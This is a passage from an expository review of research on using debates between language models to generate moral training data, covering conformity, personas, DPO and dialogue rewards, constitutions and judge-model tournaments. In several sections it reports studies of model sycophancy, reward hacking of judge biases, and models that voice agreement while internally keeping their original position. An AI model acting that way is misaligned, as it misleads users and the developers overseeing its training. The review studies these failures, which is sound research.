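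The researchers also checked the transcripts for emotional language, abstract wording and a focus on harm, which accompany the shift in people, but these did not explain it in the models. The copies' instructions to converge may have contributed to the change. Some of it may also come from thinking again rather than from discussion, since the solo models did not have six rounds in which to reconsider by themselves. *How Utilitarian Are OpenAI's Models Really?* (2026) found that OpenAI's reasoning models gave utilitarian answers 43% or 71% of the time under some wordings of a prompt, but under others they mostly refused to answer or gave a non-utilitarian answer. The direction of the group shift is consistent across six models, but its size may depend heavily on the prompt.

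### Personas and open questions

Giving a model a persona influences its verdict as well as the values it appeals to. In the relationship disputes that Liu, Song and colleagues used, people's ratings averaged 3 on a scale from 1 (blame the author) to 5 (blame the others). With GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 4 Maverick, every group of personas averaged below 3, so they all leaned towards blaming the author, but to different degrees. Right-wing authoritarian personas blamed the author most and left-wing libertarian ones least. Telling GPT-4o to imagine being one of the people in the dispute had a larger effect. Its average rose from 2.72 to 3.30 when it imagined being the author and fell to 1.82 when it imagined being the author's opponent.

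During debates, a model's persona influenced whether it gave way. Libertarian personas reached agreement more often, while authoritarian ones argued longer and agreed less. Personas high in openness and agreeableness also agreed more often, partly because they were easier to persuade. Training data from these debates may therefore favour stubborn personas over tolerant ones for reasons unrelated to their arguments. A model's confidence doesn't help detect this, because the probability it gave to its chosen rating rose during debates whether or not the rating had changed.

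Reversing the order of speakers made no significant difference to agreement or confidence in these debates, which seems to contradict the Reddit results. The results probably differ because Liu, Song and colleagues asked both personas for a rating beforehand and paired only those that disagreed. Neither speaker could then adopt the other's verdict as its first one, which caused most of the order effect in GPT-4.1. If so, asking each debater for a verdict before the debate starts would remove much of the advantage of speaking first.

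Some questions shouldn't end in a single verdict. *Arbiters of Ambivalence* (Radharapu, Revel and colleagues, 2025) tested five models in several roles on questions that people disagree about, including moral dilemmas, matters of taste and unsolved scientific problems. As an answerer, a model could agree, disagree or call the matter debatable. In a debate, two copies of the model argued opposite sides for three rounds, and a third copy picked a winner or declared a tie. The models were usually most neutral as answerers. Debate made nearly all of them less neutral on moral dilemmas and on several other kinds of question. The exceptions were Llama models, which called more ties after debates about ambiguous language. The smallest Llama model also called more ties after debates about cultural norms.

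The comparison has a weakness, because a judge that has to say which side argued better can reasonably name a winner even when the question remains open. But the researchers also tried different models as debaters, and the rate of neutral outcomes depended mostly on which model was judging and hardly at all on which models argued. If the arguments had decided these debates, the debaters' skill should have mattered more.

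### Etiquette, where there is an answer key

Debate has done better on questions about social customs. Ki, Rudinger and colleagues (2025), in *Multiple LLM Agents Debate for Equitable Cultural Alignment*, used about 2,600 short stories set in 75 countries. Each comes with a rule of local etiquette, such as giving and receiving gifts with both hands or only the right one. A model has to say whether the characters follow the rule, break it or do neither, and the dataset includes the correct answer. Seven small models debated in all 21 pairs. Both models in a pair gave an answer, commented on the other's, and then gave a final answer. If they still disagreed, a larger model, Gemma 2 27B, decided.

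Both models were right about 29.5% of the stories before the exchange and about 63.7% after it. The judge's decisions raised the share of correct final answers to 76.3%. Part of the first increase reflects greater agreement, since the measure counts only stories that both models got right. The individual debaters' accuracy rose less, from an average of about 67% when each worked alone to between 69% and 74% after debate. Stating the rule in the prompt had already raised the models' accuracy from about 49% to 67%, so it helped about twice as much as debate, even including the judge's contribution. The judging model scored 79.2% when it worked alone with the rule, better than the average debate it judged. Ki and colleagues correctly present the result as a way for small models to come close to a much larger one.

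Ki and colleagues had an answer key recording what people in each country consider polite, so when one of the small models changed its answer, they could check whether the new one was right, and usually it was. Claude changed its verdict 282 times in its debates with GPT-4.1, but with no answer key, nobody could tell how many of the changes were improvements. The tasks also differ in that Ki and colleagues gave both debaters the norm, asked only whether it applied, and paired models that made different mistakes. Choosing the right answer whenever either model in a pair had it would have given 81.9% accuracy, so the debaters had something to learn from each other.

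### What agreement is worth

Even on questions with known correct answers, exchanging arguments may add little. Hao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Flips Are Conformity*, gave exam questions to five copies of GPT-4o and studied the questions on which the copies disagreed. When the researchers asked each copy to reconsider without seeing any other answers, 37% of the answers changed. Of the answers that did not change, 29.3% switched to another copy's answer when the researchers showed the other answers without reasons. Full arguments raised individual accuracy on the disputed questions from 42.2% to 45.9%. But a majority vote over all the questions was right 77.35% of the time either way, and the arguments used 57% more text.

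The Reddit debates had no such control. Claude's first verdicts matched the ones it gave alone in only 71% to 78% of dilemmas, so some of its revisions may be ordinary instability. *Unanimity Without Persuasion* (2026) also traces most of the agreement in its debates to models reconsidering and conforming to the answers they were shown. The full arguments added only a little more agreement. A single round removed almost all disagreement, and by the third round every wrong decision was unanimous.

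Agreement is better evidence when it comes from independent judgements. A standard formula gives the number of independent opinions that n correlated ones are worth,

effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ),

where ρ is the average correlation between them. Three models with a correlation of 0.9 are worth about 1.07 opinions. Batra and colleagues estimated that three debating copies came close to one independent opinion, while copies that reconsidered alone remained more independent. Debate also produced unanimous wrong answers 3.1 to 7.4 percentage points more often than solitary reconsideration did. In moral debates, where no one can count the wrong answers, there is no reason to expect the problem to be smaller. A developer who treats three agreeing models as three votes for a norm would be counting nearly the same vote three times.

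A model's stated agreement may not reflect a change in its position. *Silent Dissent* (2026) examined the internals of models that gave up their answer to join a majority, and found that they still represented the premise behind their original answer.

The models used in the moral debates are now old. Sachdeva and van Nuenen describe theirs as outdated, partly because they lack the step-by-step reasoning of later models, and nobody appears to have repeated either their experiment or the one on group harm with models from 2026. The closest test is in Qian (2026), *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?*, where newer models, including three from the GPT-5.6 family, debated 50 survey questions on political and social issues. When instructed to use a friendly tone, the models reported strong agreement with each other's arguments in 71% to 96% of replies, compared with 10% to 19% when instructed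 to be hostile. But they rarely changed their answers, choosing the same option at the start of a debate and in their last turn in 92% to 97% of cases.

That looks like GPT-4.1's inertia in the parallel debates, though the newer models may also have had little to dispute, since they mostly agreed with one another even without instructions about tone. Some of them did revise their reasons. In one hostile debate, GPT-5.6 Terra and a model called Inkling both completely rejected the statement that university matters more for a boy than for a girl. Terra still challenged two of Inkling's reasons, that university suits everyone and that it is a fundamental right, and Inkling accepted both corrections. The debate changed neither model's verdict, but it would give a developer collecting rationales a better one.

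## How arguments become training examples

By the end of the short debate about the partner's phone, the privacy debater has warned that somebody may be checking the phone, and the protection debater has narrowed its exception to cases where the woman asks first and then sees a new sign of danger. To turn this transcript into training data, a developer has to decide what the model will read and which words the training should make more probable. This step discards much of the transcript, and the format of the training examples determines which parts.

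### Four records from one debate

The same debate could produce any of these records.

| Record | Possible content for the phone debate |
|---|---|
| Question with a reasoned answer | The woman's situation, then an answer: she should tell her partner what she has noticed, and look only if she gets no answer and sees a new sign of danger, because a partner under threat may no longer be free to choose silence |
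| Preference pair | The same question with that answer as the better one, and as the worse one: "She should leave the phone alone, because people decide which parts of their lives to share" |
| Principle with exceptions | "Do not read a partner's private messages, unless there are signs that someone is threatening them and asking has failed" |
| Reward on the dialogue | All four turns and one score, such as 4 out of 5 |

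The reasoned answer keeps the verdict, the exception and the reason for the exception. In supervised fine-tuning, the loss for one such record is

loss = −log π(y | x),

where π(y | x) is the probability that the model gives to answer y after question x. Training raises that probability, so the model learns to write this reason with this kind of verdict. It never sees the warning about the phone or the doubt about the bruises unless the writer of the record includes them. An answer can easily mention both, but then the writer, who is often another model, has to judge which of the opponent's points are worth keeping.

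Some developers don't choose a winner. *MoralReason* (2025) takes 680 ambiguous scenarios that people annotated and adds separate reasoning for utilitarianism, deontology and virtue ethics. The training rewards a model both for its decision and for reasoning that fits the theory. A model could learn what each theory recommends about the phone, but somebody still has to decide which theory it should follow when the user doesn't name one.

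A preference pair keeps the losing answer, though only as an example of what to avoid. A common way to train on pairs is direct preference optimisation (DPO), with the loss

loss = −log σ(β[log(π(y⁺|x)/π₀(y⁺|x)) − log(π(y⁻|x)/π₀(y⁻|x))]).

Here y⁺ is the better answer, y⁻ the worse one and π₀ the model before this training. The function σ turns any number into a value between 0 and 1, and β sets how strongly the comparison counts. With β = 1, the loss starts at 0.69. If training doubles the probability of the better answer and halves that of the worse one, the loss falls to 0.22. It falls by the same amount if the probability of the better answer stays the same and that of the worse one drops to a quarter. With the pair in the table, a model could therefore reduce its loss by saying less about people's right to decide what they share, even though that right is the reason for the norm.

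The two answers in the table also differ in their verdict, their length and whether they mention danger, so the pair doesn't show which difference mattered. In a more informative pair, both answers would allow the woman to look, but only one would warn that somebody may be checking the phone.

People can read a principle and object to it in a few seconds, which is hard to do with thousands of preference pairs. A principle records when a norm applies but omits the case that led to it. Before it can be used for training, another model has to apply it to examples, as in Anthropic's Constitutional AI. That model decides how to interpret the principle, including what counts as a sign of a threat.

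Rewarding the whole dialogue keeps every word the debaters wrote, but the only feedback on those words is a single number. If the exchange scores 4 out of 5, the privacy debater's useful warning gets the same credit as any bad argument either debater made. The model learns to hold discussions that end well by the scorer's standard.

Debate can also improve a dataset without supplying any of its text. *BARRED* (2026) describes a way to train classifiers that enforce a written policy. A model generates borderline examples, and several agents debate whether each one is faithful to the policy. If it isn't, their feedback is used to revise it. The classifier then trains on the examples. Applied to moral questions, this method would again produce a dataset of verdicts, though they would be better checked.

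The closest evidence to a direct comparison of training formats comes from mathematics. In *Self-Improvement of Language Models by Post-Training on Multi-Agent Debate* (Samanta, Magesh and colleagues, 2025), three copies of a small model answered a question, read one another's reasoning and answered again. The researchers counted answers that matched the majority as good and the rest as bad, without using an answer key. They then trained the models on the same debates in several ways. On one set of competition problems, debates between copies of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model reached the right answer 32.8% of the time before training. Training the model to imitate the majority's answers raised this only to 34.1%. Rewarding it for matching the majority raised it to 45.9%, and DPO on pairs of majority and minority answers raised it to 59.7%. Across four models and three datasets, a method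 that trained directly on both majority and minority answers did best in 10 of 12 combinations.

So the losing side seems worth keeping, at least as a contrast. But the method relies on the majority being right most of the time. Samanta and colleagues found that, in mathematics, training on majority answers worked about as well as training on correct answers. Pairs built from the Reddit debates would often teach a model to prefer the more stubborn debater's side. The researchers warn that their method could amplify a model's existing biases.

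### ClarityEthic

In *Explainable Ethical Assessment on Human Behaviors by Generating Conflicting Social Norms*, Sun, Gao and colleagues (2025) built ClarityEthic, a system that considers both sides when it judges an act. They started with Moral Stories, a human-written collection of norms, each paired with one act that follows it and one that breaks it. For example, for the norm that partners should share expenses, a woman discusses the cost of a new car with her partner in one version and buys the car with her partner's money in the other.

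The researchers gave ChatGPT each norm with its two acts and asked for rationales supporting and opposing each act. This isn't a debate, since neither side replies to the other. They then trained three small models. The first learns to write a rationale for or against an act. The second turns a rationale into a general norm, with the human-written norm as its target. The third gives each act one score for support and one for opposition.

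Next, they trained the two writing models to recognise when different acts fall under the same norm. Their method uses groups of three acts, two under one norm and one under another, and the loss

loss = max(0, d(same) − d(different) + α).

The models' norms for each act become points in a space where similar texts lie close together. The distance between the norms for the two related acts is d(same), and the distance to the norm for the unrelated act is d(different). The loss reaches zero once d(same) is smaller than d(different) by at least the margin α. In the phone case, reading the partner's messages in secret and asking the partner about the bruises could be a related pair, and splitting the rent an unrelated act. When a man called the emergency services about a burning house, the system's norm for his call was "It's good to help out your neighbors" without this step. Adding the step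 produced a norm about calling for help when someone is in danger, which is closer to what he did.

Given a new act, ClarityEthic writes a rationale and a norm for each side, and the side with the higher score becomes the verdict. For a woman who stays silent about a crime, it produced "It is bad to be a snitch" with a score of 0.955 and "It is good to speak up against crimes" with 0.995, so the verdict was against her silence. A dataset that stored only this verdict would lose the other norm and the fact that both sides scored above 0.95.

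ClarityEthic's scoring model reads only the act and does not weigh the two generated norms against each other. When Sun, Gao and colleagues gave it the norms as well, its accuracy on Moral Stories fell from 83.8% to 82.7%, and with the generated rationales it fell to 78.0%. On a second dataset, the norms lowered accuracy from 76.1% to 65.9%. The explanation that ClarityEthic prints beside a verdict therefore did not produce the verdict. A model trained on this output as reasoned answers would learn to pair verdicts with reasons that had no influence on them.

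Training with reasons may still have helped, because the scoring model received human norms and ChatGPT's rationales as extra input during training. An ordinary model of the same type reached 80.6% on Moral Stories, about three points lower, but its results varied by a similar amount between runs. Human raters found the generated norms about as plausible as ChatGPT's (2.42 against 2.45 out of 3) and more relevant to the act (2.28 against 2.11).

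The losing side is also left out earlier, during training. ChatGPT wrote rationales for and against every act, but under the published training objective the first model learns only to defend acts that people approved of and to criticise acts that they condemned. It is never trained to make the best case for a bad act, although it has to do this later when it writes the weaker side.

### Principles from debates about preferences

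*Inverse Constitutional AI* (2024) tries to recover the reasons behind people's choices in preference pairs. A model proposes principles that could explain the choices, and an algorithm groups similar principles and keeps one from each group. A model then tests how well each remaining principle predicts people's choices, and the best ones form a short constitution. The aim is for a model given this constitution to reproduce as many of the original choices as possible.

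The first step produces one explanation in a single pass, although people often choose a response for several conflicting reasons. *Democratic ICAI* (Kingslin, Natekar and colleagues, 2026) replaces that pass with a debate in which personas argue about why people preferred one response to the other. The debate produces several competing rationales for each comparison. The researchers distil principles from these rationales and give the principles to two kinds of judge, a language model and a decision tree. They report that, on preferences about creative work, the method predicted people's choices better on average than earlier principle-based methods and prompts that ask a model to deliberate. Language models that compared the constitutions (the sets of principles) also preferred the new ones.

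This tests the step from debate to principles, but on matters of taste, and no model is trained on the result. The debate also helps produce possible reasons for the annotators' preferences without helping to identify their real ones. Five personas can each suggest why someone preferred an answer about the phone, but they can't ask that person.

Even a good list of principles leaves much undecided. Suppose one answer tells the woman never to look, and another tells her to ask first and then look if the danger grows. A constitution contains three principles: respect people's privacy, protect people in danger, and don't act on unconfirmed suspicions. The first and third principles favour the first answer, and the second favours the other. Giving the principles equal weight selects the first answer, while giving priority to danger selects the second. A language model that reads all three principles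 could choose either.

*Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction* (Clifford, Amir et al., 2026) measured how much this matters on three sets of preferences about chatbot responses. With the principles held fixed, a language model and a simple majority vote chose the same response in only 73.4% of comparisons. Models also disagreed about what the principles meant. When two different models both thought that a principle applied, they agreed on which response it favoured 73.0% of the time, compared with 80.5% when the same model judged twice. Random choices would agree 50% of the time, so these figures show less agreement than they seem to.

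They also tried to improve the principles by discarding poor ones early and rewriting others using examples where they had failed. This raised the agreement between the two ways of applying the principles to 78.4%, but the language model's accuracy in predicting people's choices rose only from 64.5% to 65.5%. Better explanations of preferences may add little predictive accuracy, and the same problem probably limits any gain from debate. The decision trees that Kingslin and colleagues use at least make the order of priorities explicit, so a reader can see whether danger comes before privacy.

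### Principles from people's own reasons

A simpler way to find out why annotators preferred a response is to ask them. *Beyond Preferences* (Bell, Neubauer da Costa Schertel and colleagues, 2026) does this with a method called Grounded Constitutional AI, which uses a dataset of annotators' choices and their written reasons. In one comparison, a user writes a nonsense sentence and both responses politely ask for clarification. The annotator preferred the longer response, from which a model might learn that people like more detail. But the annotator's stated reason was that the shorter one, which asked the user to rephrase in English, seemed dismissive.

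The method begins by having a model rewrite each stated reason as a general principle. An algorithm groups similar principles, and a model summarises the central ones in each group. A model then tests each summary against the annotators' choices, and the researchers calculate

score = correct predictions / (relevant comparisons + 9).

The added 9 penalises principles that rarely apply. A principle that is right in 9 of 10 relevant comparisons scores 0.47, while one that is right in 70 of 100 scores 0.64. A norm about private messages would rarely come up in ordinary chatbot conversations, so it would probably score lower than a principle about clear paragraphs. Principles about serious harms have the same problem, so Bell and colleagues took half of their ten principles from a survey in which people described, in their own words, how AI should behave in general.

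The researchers compared the new constitution, built from annotators' reasons and survey principles, with ten principles from the older method, which infers reasons from the choices alone. Of 51 people who saw both constitutions, 41 personally preferred the new one and 10 the old one. On moral grounding, 43 favoured the new one and 2 the old one, with 6 ties. But the older constitution was almost entirely about style, with principles such as answering clearly and in detail, so it was unlikely to do well on that measure. Nobody tested a constitution built from the annotators' reasons without the survey principles, so the improvement may come mostly from the survey.

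When another 50 people rated the principles one at a time, the preference disappeared. The new principles had slightly lower average ratings on all nine measures, with the largest gap on fairness (4.08 against 4.33 out of 5). Bell and colleagues conclude that people judge a constitution as a whole, which suggests that developers shouldn't rely on approval of individual principles when they filter debate output.

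The researchers also used Anthropic's approach to train a small model on each constitution, then gave both models 100 prompts designed to provoke harmful responses. They coded the responses themselves and found harmful or violent suggestions in 11% of those from the model trained on the new constitution and 37% of those from the other.

A separate experiment in *PLURAL* (2026), a dataset for aligning models with the values of people in different countries, isolates the effect of human input more cleanly. It compared preference data for India generated from people's survey answers with data generated from synthetic descriptions of people with some connection to India. With the same amount of training data, the data from survey answers reduced the model's average error by 18.1%, and the data from synthetic descriptions reduced it by 7%. The synthetic people resemble the personas in a debate.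 The experiment measured values rather than reasons, but it is a reason not to assume that a well-written persona can stand in for the people it describes.

### Rewarding the dialogue

In *Learning to Negotiate*, Anantaprayoon, Babina and colleagues (2026) train a model directly on its own discussions, without a separate record. Gemini 3 Pro wrote 1,100 dilemmas. About 40% concern personal relationships, such as whether to tell a friend that their partner is cheating, and the rest are split equally between high-stakes professional decisions and everyday etiquette. The researchers also prepared 25 pairs of opposed personas, such as one who follows protocol strictly and one who improvises.

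For each dilemma, two copies of the open model Qwen3-14B take one persona each. The first copy is being trained, and the second is a frozen opponent. Both speak in each turn, and they have at most seven turns to settle on a solution. After every turn, GPT-4o-mini decides whether they have agreed on a concrete plan. If they have, the first copy writes a summary of the solution, and GPT-4o-mini scores it from 0 to 5. If they don't agree within seven turns, the score is zero.

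The model holds eight such discussions of each dilemma, and training compares them with one another:

advantage = (score − average score) / standard deviation.

Suppose one discussion of the phone case scores 5, six score 4, and one ends without agreement and scores 0. The best discussion has an advantage of about 1, the six others about 0.25 each, and the failed one about −2.5. Training makes the words of discussions with a positive advantage more probable and those of the failed one much less probable. These changes apply only to the words of the discussion, not the final summary, because the researchers wanted to improve how the model negotiates.

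During training, the share of discussions ending in agreement rose from about 91% to 97%, and the average number of turns needed fell from about 2.3 to 1.9. The researchers then compared the trained model with the original Qwen model and with a version they had trained towards the same values without negotiation. GPT-5.2 picked the better response in each pair, and a win counted only if it made the same choice when the order was swapped. In the table, 50% means no difference. The first figure in each cell is for responses in which the model always chose the most probable next word, and the second is for responses with some randomness.

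| Opponent of the negotiation-trained model | Resolving conflicts | Target values, conflict questions | Target values, open questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 57.1% / 63.0% | 59.4% / 62.2% | 51.8% / 63.4% |
| Model trained without negotiation | 67.7% / 72.8% | 49.1% / 51.4% | 38.4% / 40.4% |

The model trained without negotiation had become worse than the original at resolving conflicts, winning about 40% of those comparisons, so the training on dialogue did reverse at least some of that decline. Some of the gains are uncertain, as the 57.1% has a standard deviation of almost ten points across three runs. On open questions, the negotiation-trained model did clearly worse at expressing the target values than the model it was compared with. Since the researchers didn't test the parts of their method separately, the improvement could come from exposure to a thousand dilemmas rather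 than from arguing about them.

The score measures "Collective Agency", which several of the same researchers had defined in earlier work as the growth of knowledge, benevolence, power and vitality. Both personas are also prompted to propose solutions that increase it. A debater can argue that respecting the partner's privacy supports the partner's agency, but an argument that privacy matters for some other reason earns credit only if the final summary still scores well on Collective Agency. The method therefore trains a model to reconcile two positions under a value chosen in advance, but it can't show whether that value is the right one.

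No person evaluated the outputs either. In one test, a therapist's client confesses to a crime for which an innocent person is in prison. The trained model advised guiding the client towards a voluntary confession, which it said would ensure the prisoner's release. GPT-5.2 preferred this answer to the original model's, partly because the original model's overpromised by "ensuring" the release. But the trained model's answer made the same promise, and neither quoted answer deals with a client who refuses to come forward, which is when the therapist's two duties conflict.

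Anantaprayoon and colleagues acknowledge that faster agreement may mean premature compromise. Their rules make this likely, because a debater who holds out for seven turns scores zero even if the objection is sound. In the phone case, a privacy debater who insists that nobody knows where the bruises came from risks a zero, while one who gives in on the second turn probably scores a 4. The judge of agreement also has instructions to overlook unsettled details once the main direction is clear. The judge could treat whether the woman asks her partner before or after reading the messages as a detail, although it was the main result of the original debate.

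Training on agreement may also encourage sycophancy. *From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair* (2026) argues that a model can offer a fair range of views across a population while mirroring each individual user. In a small test with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-4o on contested questions of value, both models shifted readily towards the user's position and handled the disagreement poorly. A developer could reduce this pressure by giving some credit to discussions that end with a precise statement of what the two sides still dispute, such as whether a phone turned face down counts as a sign of danger. *Learning to Negotiate* gives such a discussion a score of zero, the same as one in which the debaters ignore each other for seven turns.

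## What a judge of moral argument rewards

In *Learning to Negotiate*, a judging model's score decided which words the trained model learned to repeat. Any method that trains on a judge's choices similarly depends on what the judge responds to, which may not be the quality of the reasons. De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet (2026) at Google DeepMind tested this on moral arguments in *Consistency Is Not Validity*. They rewarded a small language model for arguing well about dilemmas, then checked whether its moral judgement had improved. This isn't a debate, because no argument answers another, but it appears to be the closest existing test of what happens when a judge selects moral arguments for training.

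### A tournament of moral arguments

The researchers wanted dilemmas without an easy compromise, since a model could otherwise earn its reward by avoiding the choice. They had a larger model, Gemma 4 31B, read *Les Misérables*, *Pride and Prejudice*, *Moby-Dick* and *Crime and Punishment* and pick out 185 situations in which two duties conflict. Gemma also translated each situation into formal logic, as a premise P and two duties D₁ and D₂. A logic solver, a program that tests whether a set of statements can all be true together, checked whether P was compatible with each duty separately but not with both at once. Of the 185 dilemmas, 156 passed.

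For example, the premise of a dilemma might be that a child is starving and a man has no legal way to get food for the child. One duty requires him to steal bread if the child is starving, and the other forbids him to steal it. He can fulfil either duty but not both, so the dilemma passes.

The check is only as reliable as the translation because, as De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues acknowledge, the solver checks the translation and not the story. The phone case would also pass if the larger model translated it as "the partner may be in danger", "if the partner may be in danger, read the messages" and "do not read the messages". This version leaves out asking the partner first, which is how the short debate narrowed the conflict. Even the sample translation in the researchers' instructions would fail the check, because its premise that the man has already stolen the bread contradicts the duty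 not to steal it. The researchers add that their logic can't express that one duty outweighs another, although many dilemmas depend on this.

The researchers paired each dilemma with five ethical theories (Kant's ethics of duty, utilitarianism, virtue ethics, care ethics and social contract theory), which made 780 prompts. Gemma 4 E4B, the small model in training, wrote eight answers to each prompt. The same model then judged all 28 pairs of answers in both orders, making 56 judgements per prompt. It considered a list of questions, such as whether the premises support the conclusion and whether the argument rebuts likely objections, but only its verdict on overall quality counted. If that verdict changed with the order, the researchers treated the pair as a tie.

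All eight answers to a prompt argue from the same theory, so the judge never had to choose between, say, a Kantian answer and a utilitarian one. The tournament can therefore train a model to argue from a given theory, but not to choose the theory that suits the case.

The comparisons give each answer a strength s, through a formula that allows for ties:

P(i beats j) = e^(s_i) / (e^(s_i) + ν·e^(s_j)).

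The number ν is greater than 1, and a larger ν makes ties more common. If ν is 1.5 and two answers have strengths of 1 and 0, the stronger one wins with probability 2.718 / (2.718 + 1.5), or about 0.64. The weaker one wins with probability 1 / (1 + 1.5 × 2.718), or about 0.20, which leaves about 0.16 for a tie.

Because judging models tend to favour long answers, the researchers subtracted a penalty:

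reward = s − 0.3 × z,

where z is the number of standard deviations by which the answer is longer than the average of its group of eight. As in *Learning to Negotiate*, training then favoured answers that beat the average, here the average of the other seven.

### How well the judge rated arguments

The researchers tested the judge on 15,000 pairs of arguments on general topics, written by people and rated for quality by other people. Before training, the small model gave the same verdict on about two thirds of the pairs regardless of which argument came first. In 78.5% of those, it chose the argument that people had rated higher. That share was 55.0%, little better than chance, where people only slightly preferred one argument, and 93.3% where they strongly preferred one.

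The judge's 78.5% agreement with people leaves out the 33.5% of pairs on which it flipped or called a tie. If it had guessed at random on those, it would have agreed with people on about 69% of all pairs (0.665 × 78.5% + 0.335 × 50%). The 31B model agreed with people about as often when it reached a verdict (80.4%) but left only 10.7% of the pairs unresolved.

This is reasonable agreement for a small model, but the test shows only that the judge can often tell which of two human-written arguments people would call better. During training it read its own essays, which averaged about 780 words at first, and nobody compared its verdicts on those essays with human verdicts. People can also rate an argument highly when its conclusion is wrong.

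### The style that won

The model went through all the prompts twice, and the researchers compared 101 features of its language across the two passes. Its answers were more commanding in the second pass. "Must" and "should" became 24% to 49% more frequent, depending on the theory. "Because" became 22% to 29% less frequent under four of the theories and hardly changed under social contract theory. "Even if" and "no matter" became 30% to 50% less frequent under all five.

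This is discouraging for anyone who wants training data that contains reasons. The exception in the phone case depends on the words that became rarer. A good answer might say that the woman may look even if her partner objects, because somebody else may be forcing the silence. A developer who collected the later answers would get more instructions and fewer words that introduce reasons and concessions.

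Longer answers explain some of the shift. After the researchers allowed for length, the rise in "must" and "should" shrank from about one standard deviation to a quarter of one. "Can", "may" and "might" also became more common under every theory except Kant's, so the model didn't simply become dogmatic.

The style came mainly from the judge. Of all the features that changed, "must" and "should" were the most strongly associated with a high reward. When the researchers repeated the training with dilemmas that a model had invented, 69% of the changes in language reappeared at nearly full strength, so the nineteenth-century novels explain little of the style. When instructed to argue from Kant's theory, the model wrote more about what people must do, but its use of Kantian vocabulary fell from 21.9 to 18.9 words per thousand.

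The length penalty also failed to keep the answers short. They grew from 780 to 1,078 words on average, because the penalty compares each answer only with the seven others in its group. If all eight get longer together, none of them is penalized for it.

### Steadier verdicts without better judgement

The researchers then gave the model three tests it had not seen in training. One measures whether its verdicts stay consistent when something irrelevant changes. It uses 680 ambiguous two-option scenarios and counts how often the verdict flips when the options swap places.

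The other tests measure validity, or whether a judgement is sound. One uses 1,391 posts from people asking for everyday advice. It counts a response as sycophantic if the model sides with whoever is telling the story, even when the same conflict is retold from the other side. A sycophantic model would tell the woman that she was right to look at the phone and tell her partner that she was wrong. The test also records how often the model accepts a questionable framing, for example by simply explaining how to unlock the phone unnoticed if the woman asked. In the last test, which uses 709 classical fables and altered versions of them, the model must pick the right moral from five.

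For comparison, the researchers gave the untrained model four worked examples in its prompt, chosen either at random or to counteract the fault the test measures. The table gives percentages.

| Measure | Before training | After training | Untrained, random examples | Untrained, targeted examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Presentation flips | 14.3 | 6.6 | 4.3 | 2.1 |
| Indirect or hedged advice | 25.5 | 6.2 | 1.0 | 0.1 |
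| Sycophancy | 45.3 | 44.0 | 48.8 | 26.8 |
| Accepting the user's framing | 5.2 | 7.5 | 81.4 | 29.0 |
| Correct morals for fables | 56.5 | 53.4 | – | – |

Training more than halved the flips and made the advice much more direct. But sycophancy barely changed, and the model accepted the user's framing slightly more often and did worse on the fables. The untrained model's results show that consistency can mean little. Given four random examples, it flipped even less often than the trained model, but it accepted the user's framing in 81.4% of cases.

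If a dilemma has one better option, each flip means that one of the two verdicts is wrong. A flip rate of 14.3% therefore implies that at least 7.15% of the verdicts are wrong, and a rate of 6.6% lowers that minimum to 3.3%. The flip rate doesn't set a maximum, because a model that always chose privacy would never flip but would be wrong every time the danger mattered more.

The figures for framing depend heavily on which model scores the answers. In the table, the model scored its own answers, except in the runs with examples, where the untrained model scored them. When the 31B model scored the same answers, the small model's rate of accepting the user's framing was 54.3% before training and 58.6% after. The rate rose under both scorers, but its level differed tenfold between them, and the researchers rely only on the direction of the change. The fables have a different weakness, since each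 has a single reference moral and identifying it is partly reading comprehension.

De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues suggest that a model rewarded for verdicts learns to reach one, and that the easiest premise to base it on is the one in the prompt. The tournament doesn't penalise false premises, so the model has no incentive to question what the user tells it. In the phone case, such a model might assume that the bruises came from an attacker and confidently advise the woman to look. The researchers haven't tested whether the model accepts the user's framing more as it becomes more decisive during training, as their explanation predicts.

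Training made the model more consistent when answering but less consistent when judging people's arguments. As a judge, it flipped on 38.5% of pairs, up from 29.9% before training.

They also ran the training with the invented dilemmas, and then in a version that trained the model's hidden reasoning, which the main run had left alone. Both versions reduced flips about as much as the main run but were more sycophantic. Training the hidden reasoning recovered 2.1 points of accuracy on the fables, but the model accepted the user's framing 5.8 points more often.

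The researchers state most of the experiment's limits. They trained one small model, and each version only once. No person rated the trained model's arguments, so we don't know whether people would have found them better or only firmer. The model always judged itself, so a separate or larger judge might not have rewarded the same style. The 31B judge flipped much less often, so it might have done better, but nobody trained against it.

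### Biases that travel with the argument

In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a judging model's score is the sum of three parts:

score = true quality + bias + noise.

Suppose one answer about the phone has a true quality of 7 and another has 6.5, but the judge's bias towards firm language adds 1 to the second answer's score. The judge then scores them 7 and 7.5, and training favours the worse answer. Reward hacking occurs when training keeps increasing the bias part of the score instead of the quality part.

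The formula also helps explain the DeepMind results. Repeating a judgement many times averages out the noise, and swapping the order of the answers cancels a preference for whichever comes first. But a preference for "must" favours the same answer in either order. The tournament therefore removed errors that made verdicts flip, but not consistent biases like this one.

*Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) lists several such biases, including a preference for longer responses. Another is fallacy oversight, where a judge ignores broken reasoning as long as the final result looks right. This is the most damaging one for moral training data, because the reasoning is what the developer wants to collect.

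One alternative is to give the judge a checklist. MoReBench, a test of moral reasoning, uses checklists of 10 to 30 criteria that philosophers wrote for each dilemma, and even the best models scored poorly. Zhu and Lazar (2026), in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, argue that the checklists partly caused the low scores. They found that 44% of the human-written checklists broke the benchmark's rule that criteria should be general, and that rewriting the checklists to follow it raised the models' scores by an average of 18.4 points.

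The researchers also asked models to write checklists themselves, as the philosophers had. Claude Opus 4.6 covered 89.0% of the philosophers' points this way, compared with 70.9% in an ordinary answer. A model trained against a checklist could therefore raise its score by listing everything that might matter without weighing it. Even Llama 3.2 3B, a much smaller model, covered 81.2% of the points in its checklists, so either small models know nearly as much about ethics as large ones, or covering a list is too easy to show much.

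Human judges have biases too. In Liu and colleagues' experiment with rhetorical tricks in detective puzzles, judges were right 63% of the time when the truthful side spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. The 88 participants who correctly identified which side was using a trick chose that side less often than the other participants did (48% against 63%). The tricks may have had more effect than ordinary rhetoric would, because the researchers kept only debates whose tricks had already swayed at least one judging model.

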